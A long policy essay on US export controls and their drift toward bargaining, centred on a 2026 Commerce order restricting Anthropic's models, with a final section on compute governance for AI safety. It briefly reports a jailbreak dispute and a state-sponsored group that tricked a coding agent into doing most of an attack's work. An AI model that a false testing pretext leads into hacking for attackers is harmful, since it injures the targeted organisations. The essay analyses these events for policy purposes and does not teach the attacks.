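Foster's plan to license the operation of chips would need a new law, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used powers it already had to cut foreigners off from two AI models. It sent an "is informed" letter, which it had also used for ethane and for Nvidia's H20 chip, to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could have access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Most users did not get them back until 1 July.

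### Two models and a letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and held it back from wide release. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a preview version had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

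Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It covered exports abroad as well as "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve a programmer in Toronto or a French student on a visa in Boston, and to let its own foreign employees use the models. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

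### How a letter differs from a published rule

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends letters like the one to Anthropic about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and a public rule often follows. These letters usually concern particular customers, but the one to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

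Any company can read a published BIS rule and work out whether it applies. Lutnick's letter was not public until Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June. Even then, OpenAI or Google could not have learned from it which model abilities would lead to the same restrictions on them. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary.

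The difference in public comment is smaller than it looks, because ECRA lets BIS issue most rules without first asking for comments. But Lutnick relied partly on ECRA's section on "emerging" technologies, which the department had apparently never used this way. Two House members from each party asked whether the department had followed that section's interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The other departments that review licence applications did not have to approve the letter.

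ECRA also exempts BIS from the law under which courts usually decide whether an agency acted reasonably, so anyone challenging a letter or a rule mostly has to argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A letter to one company may also go unchallenged because the company prefers to negotiate. Anthropic negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). The government withdrew the order a week later, which left the court little to undo.

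### Is using a model an export?

The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but it applied the restriction worldwide. The law firm Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern. A worldwide restriction is easier to defend for an online service than for a machine tool, because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Singapore without Anthropic finding out.

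A more basic problem is that someone who uses a model online receives its answers but not its weights. BIS's old opinions on cloud computing implied that such use was not an export, and the Diffusion Rule had not restricted it either. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to the model with the treatment of ordinary software under the export rules. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though an expert could, with much effort, reconstruct the original code from it. The department could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers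 of doing this.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers the narrower theory that a model's answer might count as controlled technology if it contained what someone needed to build a cyberweapon. This theory would cover dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers. BIS's November rule on remote access avoided the problem by regulating chips instead.

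### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other hostile countries would use the models. A Chinese state-sponsored group had already used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, as the company disclosed in November 2025. The group had convinced the model that it was testing defences, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

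The immediate trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

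In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying this standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases.

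Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of such models. Publishing even a summary of its assessment would have helped settle the dispute. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but thinks it should do so through a process set out in law.

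### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Rozenshtein had pointed out that a ban on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

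Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks they "now presented". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access returned on 1 July. Anthropic had added classifiers, programs that detect and block certain requests, to stop more hacking-related tasks. As a result, some ordinary coding work would temporarily go to an older model. Anthropic also promised the government pre-release access to models and safeguards, information about jailbreaks and misuse, and resources for joint research.

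Neither side said which of these steps, if any, the government had required. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear what had changed officials' minds. All the known steps addressed the danger the government had described. But President Trump had also said, ten days before the letter, that early access to future models would be voluntary. Anthropic had already worked with the government to test Fable, so its promise of early access partly continued what it was already doing.

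### Users abroad

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the models without warning, and their contracts generally offered no remedy. Some companies had built the models into their daily work and had to stop in the middle of tasks. American customers lost access too, but the first organisations to get Mythos back were American. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

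Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and even afterward could deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. But training a leading AI model is too expensive for most countries, so they are more likely to use models that anyone can download.

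The best open models are Chinese, and they were weaker at hacking than the strongest closed models. In July, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated attack on a corporate network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The June order could therefore have denied foreign spies hacking ability they could not easily replace, but it also gave foreign customers a reason to accept a somewhat weaker model that Washington could not switch off.

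### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company described the limit as short-term. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

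OpenAI said it was helping to work out a process under an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to help the government select those partners.

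The order says that nothing in the section on this framework authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this limits only that section, and a later passage preserves departments' existing legal powers, including BIS's powers under ECRA. The letter to Anthropic was therefore consistent with the order's wording, though it made early access look less voluntary.

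### Licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has in practice created a licensing system. It points out that the government forced one company's models offline and that, two weeks later, another company limited a release at the government's request. Commentators on the right have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the executive order was really creating an involuntary system of approval before release.

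Testimony from Kessler, the head of BIS, gives developers good reason to treat a government request as an instruction. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path.

The government has no ordinary licensing law that would make it illegal to release a model without permission, so it has to use export law, which on paper restricts only foreign access. In June the order amounted to a domestic ban as well, because Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality. A company that could check might keep serving its American customers, so the government's power over domestic releases depends partly on how developers verify their users.

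Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the White House declined to publish it (Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026)). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since they could show attackers what to try. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know when the government will review their models.

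### Protection or pressure?

The letter may have been a proper response to a dangerous model. Anthropic had warned about Mythos, and Chinese hackers had already misused one of the company's products. Officials lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests they were worried about more than one company. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

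The other possibility is that the administration was pressuring a company it disliked. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. After the export letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves why that was the right move".

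In August a federal judge found that those earlier measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The next month, a divided appeals court ruled in a parallel case that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither decision was about the export letter, which came from a different department under a different law.

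No public evidence shows that the quarrel with the Pentagon caused the letter, but the government has not released the technical assessment that might rule this out. It also sent Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request. Sacks said Anthropic had first refused a reasonable request, which, if true, would explain the difference. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration contacted the company on the Friday it sent the letter, which would have left only hours to fix anything. The four House members asked Lutnick when officials had first raised the problem, and whether other models with similar abilities had faced the same test.

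## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the ten cases on the four signs that a control's purpose may have changed. "Partly" means that the case's link to security is weak or disputed.

| Case | Stated aim widened | Reach beyond the threat | Conditions unrelated to the danger | Used to win an unrelated concession | Who decided | Criteria published | What ended or checked the drift |
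|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Yes | Yes | None known | Partly | Member governments; the President on the pipeline | No | Allied refusal, then the Soviet collapse |
| Encryption | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | State, then Commerce, with the NSA and Justice | Partly | Industry resistance and lawsuits |
| Satellites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Presidents, then Congress | Partly | The 1998 act, then the 2012 reform |
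| October 2022 chip rules | Broad from the start | Partly | No | No | BIS and the White House | Yes | Little, though allies were slow to join |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | BIS | Mostly | A new administration |
| H20 and H200 sales | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The President and cabinet | H200 only | Beijing's resistance; Congress close to acting |
| Gulf licences | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | The President and Commerce | Partly | Nothing so far |
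| Worldwide licensing and remote access | March draft only | Partly | March draft only | No | Commerce, then Treasury and the National Security Council | November rule only | Commerce withdrew the draft |
| Chip-tracking bills | In early drafts | No | No | No | Congress | Yes | A House committee narrowed the text |
| Order on Anthropic's models | Unclear | Yes | None known | None known | The Commerce Secretary | No | Talks with the company |

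In nearly every case, officials or lawmakers widened the aim of the controls or proposed to. Clear trades for an unrelated concession are much rarer, and the two in the table date from 2025 or later, as does the ethane control. Washington also bargained over the Siberian pipeline and satellite launches, but much of what it got in return concerned security.

These are all cases that became controversial, so they can show how a control's purpose drifts but not how often.

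### Why purposes drift

Vague laws made most of these uses easier to defend, and the laws were broad long before AI. ACUS's *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), a recommendation from a federal advisory agency, lists three aims of the system that the United States built after the Second World War, including easing shortages at home and directing scarce goods towards rebuilding Europe. The Export Administration Act of 1979 still allowed controls to protect the economy from an "excessive drain of scarce materials". ECRA's statement of policy does not include this purpose. BIS's requirement that H200 sales to China not delay American orders fits the 1979 act better than ECRA.

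But a vague law does not explain when drift happens. The same law, ECRA, was in force in 2022, when BIS published its thresholds and asked for no money, and in 2025, when President Trump asked Nvidia for a share of its revenue.

Officials' discretion over individual cases explains more. The Biden administration widened the aims of the chip controls mostly through long, published rules, while the Trump administration made most of its trades through private letters, individual licences and unpublished conditions. A negotiator needs to be able to impose and lift controls quickly, and fixed public criteria make that harder. They do not rule out a trade, though, since BIS published the technical limits for the H200 while the government charged 25 per cent.

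ECRA gives officials much of this discretion by exempting most of their decisions from the usual public comment and court review. The 1979 act had already exempted the Commerce Department from ordinary court review, according to an appendix to a National Academies report. The current U.S. Code requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations and to explain why. A letter to a single company does not amend the regulations, so officials can probably send one without notifying Congress.

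Adding a condition to a licence also takes the government very little money or political effort. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States. American Affairs' *Reviving Economic Statecraft for National Security* recounts that passing the act took two years of debate and a closed-door security briefing to win over Republican opponents. The Commerce Department did not need a vote or a budget to ask the UAE to invest in American data centres.

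Companies and their customers bear much of the burden. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports a March 2026 survey of semiconductor and information technology companies in which 56 per cent said their licence reviews took more than 180 days on average, twice the limit in BIS's regulation, and 54 per cent said they had lost business because of delays. The survey does not show how much of the delay came from bargaining, and BIS had also lost staff.

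Lobbying by companies that stood to gain explains fewer of the cases than critics suspect. It fits the satellite case, where American rocket makers wanted protection from cheap Chinese launches and got quotas and minimum prices. But Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm lobbied the government for months against restricting sales to China. American Affairs cites this as a reason to doubt that national security was a "fig leaf" for holding back Chinese competitors. The lobbying is good evidence of what the chipmakers wanted, but weaker evidence about American toolmakers, which wanted Washington to restrict their Dutch and Japanese rivals too.

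Lobbying better explains the loosening of 2025. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits the H20 reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. It describes a split between security officials, who wanted to keep the chips from China, and technology executives, who wanted to sell them. When the administration invited public comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American AI hardware. Either the companies changed their minds within months or they lobbied in private. However, Huang bargained down the government's share of H20 revenue, so the idea of taking a share came from the administration, not the industry.

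### Watching and cutting off

The remaining explanation is that governments are tempted to use a chokepoint when they have one. The best-known version of this argument is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. It argues that banks, companies and internet users tend to join whichever global network already has the most members, because that is cheaper and more useful. A few hubs therefore end up handling most of the traffic, and most of those hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States. The companies that build the hubs seek profit and efficiency, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it for its own purposes.

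The government can do this in two ways. It can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else. Or it can cut others off, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

A government also needs the right laws and agencies at home. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries the messages banks use to arrange payments. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its allies could watch SWIFT's traffic and exclude banks from the network, as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could obtain information from the companies that ran the hubs, but it lacked the institutions to order them to cut off other countries.

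AI chips are closer to the reverse of the internet case, because BIS has strong powers to cut buyers off but often cannot see where chips go. Several newer measures would help it track them. American companies now have to report their shipments to five countries, and the Chip Security Act would add location checks. The encryption controls were mostly about surveillance from the start, because they protected the NSA's ability to read foreign messages.

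Farrell and Newman do not expect governments to gain this kind of power from commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared network. Edward Fishman is stricter, arguing in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly. Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. The older cases support Fishman's view. American companies never had a near monopoly on communications satellites, and customers turned to European satellites. The Soviet Union built its own turbines when Washington tried to stop the pipeline.

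A near monopoly therefore helps explain which controls have force, but not what a government will use them for. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as using a position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others". By that definition, trading the H20 for magnets was an ordinary use of a chokepoint. But Nvidia already dominated the market in 2023, when the Biden administration used the same chokepoint to deny chips to China and refused to bargain over them.

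Using a chokepoint also gives other countries a reason to stop depending on it. After BIS restricted chip design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese suppliers. BIS lifted the restriction within weeks, but CSIS finds that Beijing's sense of urgency lasted longer. China has also used its own chokepoints against other countries. It placed export controls on Japan in January 2026, and in the first two months its rare earth shipments there fell by 78 per cent.

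Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips will not remain a chokepoint, because developers keep finding ways to build good models with less computing power. An official who believes this has a reason to bargain with the controls now, while they still provide leverage.

### Is "mission creep" the right term?

The United States bargained with export controls in 1988, when President Reagan made satellite licences depend on a trade agreement. President Clinton's officials later offered China more launches in return for restraint on missiles. CSIS is therefore wrong to claim that in the past "export controls were never treated as bargaining chips". It uses "mission creep" for the change from narrow controls that many countries shared to broad ones that Washington imposes alone, but there was never a time when everyone agreed on a narrow military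 purpose. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on CoCom's lessons for controls on China, describes the committee as an effort to deny the Warsaw Pact "cutting-edge military technology". CoCom's members argued for decades over whether to weaken the Soviet economy as well.

The law has always allowed export controls for foreign policy reasons, so defenders of recent policy can rightly say that the newer uses are not illegal simply because they are not military. This defense is weaker when officials used a particular control for a reason other than the one they gave, as they did with ethane. The U.S. Code also lists, among the purposes of export controls, keeping them focused on "core technologies" that could pose a serious security threat, which is hard to reconcile with a control on ethane, a raw material for plastics.

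Another objection is that the chip controls aimed at a technological lead from the beginning. Jake Sullivan described that aim three weeks before BIS issued the October 2022 rule, so Trump's officials did not invent it. This makes 2022 a poor baseline for arguing that narrow controls later expanded. However, the number of restricted companies did grow. By CSIS's count, BIS added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List between 2014 and 2018, 50 a year between 2019 and 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Many of the companies added later had helped Russia evade controls, which was a security reason for listing them, but one separate from China's progress in AI.

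The range of controlled products has also grown. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* points to controls on cloud computing and on Anthropic's models. This expansion can still fit the controls' original security purpose, because a government that wants to keep a hostile army from using advanced AI may have to control rented chips as well as exported ones.

Some bargaining also improves security, as when the Biden administration got G42 to cut its ties with Chinese technology companies. Rare earths are a harder case. American weapons makers need them, but getting them did not make H20 chips in China any less useful to the Chinese army. The government accepted one security risk to reduce another, which can be reasonable but is difficult to judge unless officials explain how they weighed the two.

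Just Security proposes bargaining with old controls that no longer protect much, such as those on some machine tools that China can already get elsewhere. Trading these controls away would be safe, but China would have little reason to make concessions for goods it can already get.

The objection to the term "creep" that best fits the record is that it suggests a power that keeps growing, when many recent changes loosened the controls. Since 2025 the administration has dropped the Diffusion Rule, approved H200 exports to China and let the UAE's main buyers import chips without licences.

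The term covers two different things a government can do. It can expand a control's purpose by adding other aims to the original protection. The Biden administration did this when it set out to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, as well as deny chips to China's army. Such an expansion mainly burdens buyers who pose little danger, such as companies in Poland or Switzerland. A government can also give up some of the protection to get something else, as the Trump administration did with the H20. The original danger then returns if the government's first assessment was correct. A control can therefore get looser while officials use it for more purposes.

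The ethane control fits neither description well, because it seems to have had no real security purpose to expand or give up. Just Security calls such controls "transactional", in contrast to "foundational" controls, which it says should not be negotiable. A control can move from one category to the other, as the H20 case shows. Officials restricted the chip on security grounds and were bargaining with it three months later.

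Officials added aims to the controls step by step between the first Huawei restrictions in 2019 and the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, so "mission creep" is a fair name for that period. The term is misleading for most of what came after, which is better described as "leverage" because the Trump administration made its trades deliberately and often announced them.

### What Biden and Trump had in common

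Both administrations treated a lead in AI as a security interest, claimed authority over chips made abroad and pressed allies to follow. Chatham House criticises both for seeing advanced chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with. Both also tried to keep a large share of the world's computing power in the United States. Biden's officials used the Diffusion Rule to do this, and Trump's used the cap on H200 sales to China and the investment conditions in the Gulf.

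Since 2025, the chip controls have involved three new practices. Officials have lifted controls openly in return for trade concessions, the government has taken a share of sales, and BIS has cited foreign investment as a reason to ease a control. Reagan and Clinton bargained with satellite licences, but they did not ask for a percentage of sales. Trump said of the H200 policy that "the United States is getting 25% of the chips", measured in dollars, according to Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*.

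*Walling Off China* (2025) quotes Sullivan telling the magazine The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation". He was defending his own policy, though. The Biden administration did not trade the controls for economic concessions, but it never had to deal with a rare earth cut-off like the one in 2025, so its record doesn't show what it would have done under that pressure.

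The trade truce also affected controls that nobody had offered to bargain away. CSIS found that after the Busan meeting in October 2025, Washington effectively paused all export control actions that might be seen to affect China. The remote-access rule that BIS issued in November 2026 was a major exception.

### Which checks worked

No final court ruling ended any of the ten controls. Companies often preferred to negotiate, and the government relaxed the encryption rules and withdrew the Anthropic order before judges could settle the main questions. Judges can still hear constitutional claims, but nobody has brought a decisive case over the payments for chip sales. When courts limit one power, a president may turn to another. CEPA's *US Chips and China* suggests that export controls could become more attractive to the executive branch after the Supreme Court limited the president's power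 to impose some tariffs.

Congress has been more effective, but slow and blunt. Its 1998 act took away the president's power to move satellites off the munitions list, and China's commercial launches soon fell to zero. The act also left ordinary satellites under rules meant for weapons until 2014. Congress now has fewer occasions to step in because ECRA, the main export control law, has no expiry date, as Fergusson and Kerr note.

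The defence bill of December 2026 would be Congress's strongest check so far on bargaining over chip controls. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that, according to a former Biden official, the bill would ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. A future president could not then simply trade either restriction away. But the chip measures gained support from the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed, and a year of open bargaining might not have been enough to get them this far. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies had lobbied the White House to remove or soften the measures.

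Allies changed US policy most quickly when they had their own suppliers. Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions five months after extending them to European companies, which had kept delivering equipment. Allied governments have less power to defy the chip controls because their toolmakers use American parts. They can still decline to adopt matching controls, and CSIS thinks they have more reason to refuse if they expect Washington to trade away its own controls.

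China has limited what the United States gained from some of its trades over export controls. Howell notes in his article for CSIS that Chinese customs officials told agents in January 2026 that H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country. But China's withholding of rare earths also gave Washington a reason to start trading controls.

Industry was a strong check on the encryption rules, because few customers wanted products that gave the government a spare decryption key. In the other cases, companies have opposed any measure that cost them sales. They fought both the Diffusion Rule, which had partly industrial aims, and chip tracking, which is aimed directly at smuggling.

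Officials have found review by other departments the easiest check to avoid. Congress has allowed the departments to settle disputes over satellites, some jet engine technology and emerging technologies by majority vote, so the chair of the interagency committee does not have to decide alone. But officials sent the letter to Anthropic without this review, and the process for adding companies to the UAE's list of approved buyers leaves out the Defense and Energy Departments.

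## What this means for compute controls justified by AI safety

Some AI safety researchers want governments to have more power over chips because they fear that a very capable AI system could escape human control or help someone kill millions of people. They want a way to stop developers from training such a system. Their approach, called compute governance, uses control over computing power to monitor or limit AI development. It would depend on the same few factories, and often the same export laws, that Washington has used for bargaining since 2025.

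### Why researchers chose chips

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to train a model. Data and algorithms are hard to control because copying them is almost free. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. The largest training runs draw more than 100 megawatts, so outsiders can find the buildings that house them. A seller can refuse to deliver a chip. Regulators can also limit the number of calculations in a training run before it starts, whereas they often learn what a model can do only after training.

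Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59. The most advanced AI chips are also only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so governments could control them without restricting most of the chip industry.

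These advantages shrink as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more. At the estimated rate of progress, a developer who needed 10,000 H100s to train a model could match its ability five years later with about 41 (10,000 ÷ 3^5), which would fit in one room. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would become unworkable before the other parts of a treaty did.

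### A non-proliferation regime for chips

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international AI agency would set safety standards for training advanced models and check whether countries met them. Member states would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country that failed the check until it met the standards. Belfield expects this to work because chips go out of date quickly, so no country could rely on a stockpile for long. The agreement would need active help from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

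Belfield describes the October 2022 controls as the beginnings of such a regime and discusses three drawbacks: smuggling, resentment among countries that cannot buy chips, and tension with China. Belfield does not discuss the risk that exporters would trade access for something other than safety. Belfield thought the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent losing access if they did not regulate AI. The following year, Washington offered both countries chips, partly in return for investment.

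Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, propose a much stricter system, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. That is a hundredth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling models. The coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 calculations and five years to perform 10^24. The coalition would use export controls against countries that stayed out, and could escalate to sanctions or other ways of disrupting their work.

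Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse parts of this plan for authoritarian ends, because it centralises data centres and tracks researchers. They argue that having no agreement would be more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards.

### Hardware that proves compliance

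Rival governments may not trust any inspector, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to each AI chip to act as a trusted third party. A second processor in a tamper-proof case would monitor the chip's work. It could confirm, for example, that the chip had taken no part in a forbidden training run, without revealing the owner's code or data. The design would be open for anyone to check.

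*Part III* of the same series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes agreements that only verify compliance from agreements that also enforce it. If the hardware only verified compliance, other governments would have to decide how to respond to a violation. Hardware that also enforced the rules would block forbidden computations, and its rules could be changed only if all or most of the member states had signed the new ones.

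Aarne and Petrie write that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse in many ways". They want governments to restrict its use to genuine threats to international security, if necessary in their constitutions, and to keep it off personal devices. Chips could also permanently allow small amounts of computing. If chips needed a licence to run, a licence from any one of, say, five major states could be enough, so a chip would stop working only if all five refused.

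### The argument from drift

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports compute governance, warned that powerful companies might try to use the state's control over computing power for their own ends. The bargaining since then supports a broader argument:

1. A safety chokepoint needs a controller strong enough to deny people chips or stop the chips from working.
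2. Governments with that kind of power over chips have used it for other ends.
3. Whoever controlled a safety chokepoint would face similar temptations and similarly weak limits.
4. Therefore, the controller of a safety chokepoint would probably use it for other ends too.

How powerful the controller must be depends on how the controls are designed. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations, but only four include kill switches and only three include export controls on AI chips. Aarne and Petrie argue that verification alone would not significantly increase governments' ability to abuse their power. But verification won't stop anyone from cheating unless cheating has consequences. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want to make dangerous training "not only illegal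 but logistically and technically infeasible", which would require a very powerful controller.

Washington might not be the one applying the controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the American lead in AI is so large that China threatens war, and the two governments then agree to let China verify that American developers are moving slowly. China might use that arrangement as leverage, which the United States could not do.

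The record supports the claim about past behaviour, but less firmly than recent news suggests, because clear cases of trading export controls for unrelated concessions are rare and all date from the second Trump administration. A body that controls compute for safety reasons might therefore behave well for years, but the people who set it up could not choose their successors.

### Are export controls a fair sample?

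Export controls may be diverted to other purposes more easily than safety controls would be. Their legal purposes include foreign policy, which covers most kinds of bargaining, and they mainly burden foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. A domestic limit on training would burden American companies and voters, who could object. Governments would also probably not accept anything as strict as these treaties unless they believed that AI was about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and a government that believed this would have more reason to refuse to give up the controls in exchange for other concessions.

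Fear of the danger may not be enough to keep governments from bargaining with safety controls, though. American officials took the threat from Chinese missiles seriously in the 1990s and still offered China satellite launches that could help it improve them. AI chips also have far more commercial value than most of the goods that arms control treaties cover. Whoever ran the controls could decide who got to build one of the world's most valuable industries, so the temptation to use them for other purposes might be greater than in most of the ten cases.

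An international body would probably bargain less with its controls, because its members would have to agree on any deal. CoCom is not known to have approved any sale in return for investment. But shared control does not rule out bargaining. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at Washington's urging, allowed civilian nuclear sales to India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India accepted inspections of its civilian reactors, but the United States also wanted India as a strategic partner. Scher and colleagues would begin with a council of only the United States and China, and those two could make deals that harm other countries.

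The argument from drift is therefore strong against a safety chokepoint that one government controls under a law like ECRA, and weaker against one that several rivals control together. Whether such a chokepoint is worth having also depends on how likely the danger is. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI development has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction could accept a good deal of trade bargaining to prevent it, while to someone who thinks the danger is remote, the chokepoint would give governments a powerful tool for little benefit.

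### The case for dispersing computing power

Supporters of decentralised AI would remove the chokepoint instead. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes its method as one that "attacks this bottleneck directly". If developers can divide training into pieces small enough for consumer hardware, networks of small participants could train capable models without a large data centre. A government could not then stop training by pressuring a single supplier or closing a single building.

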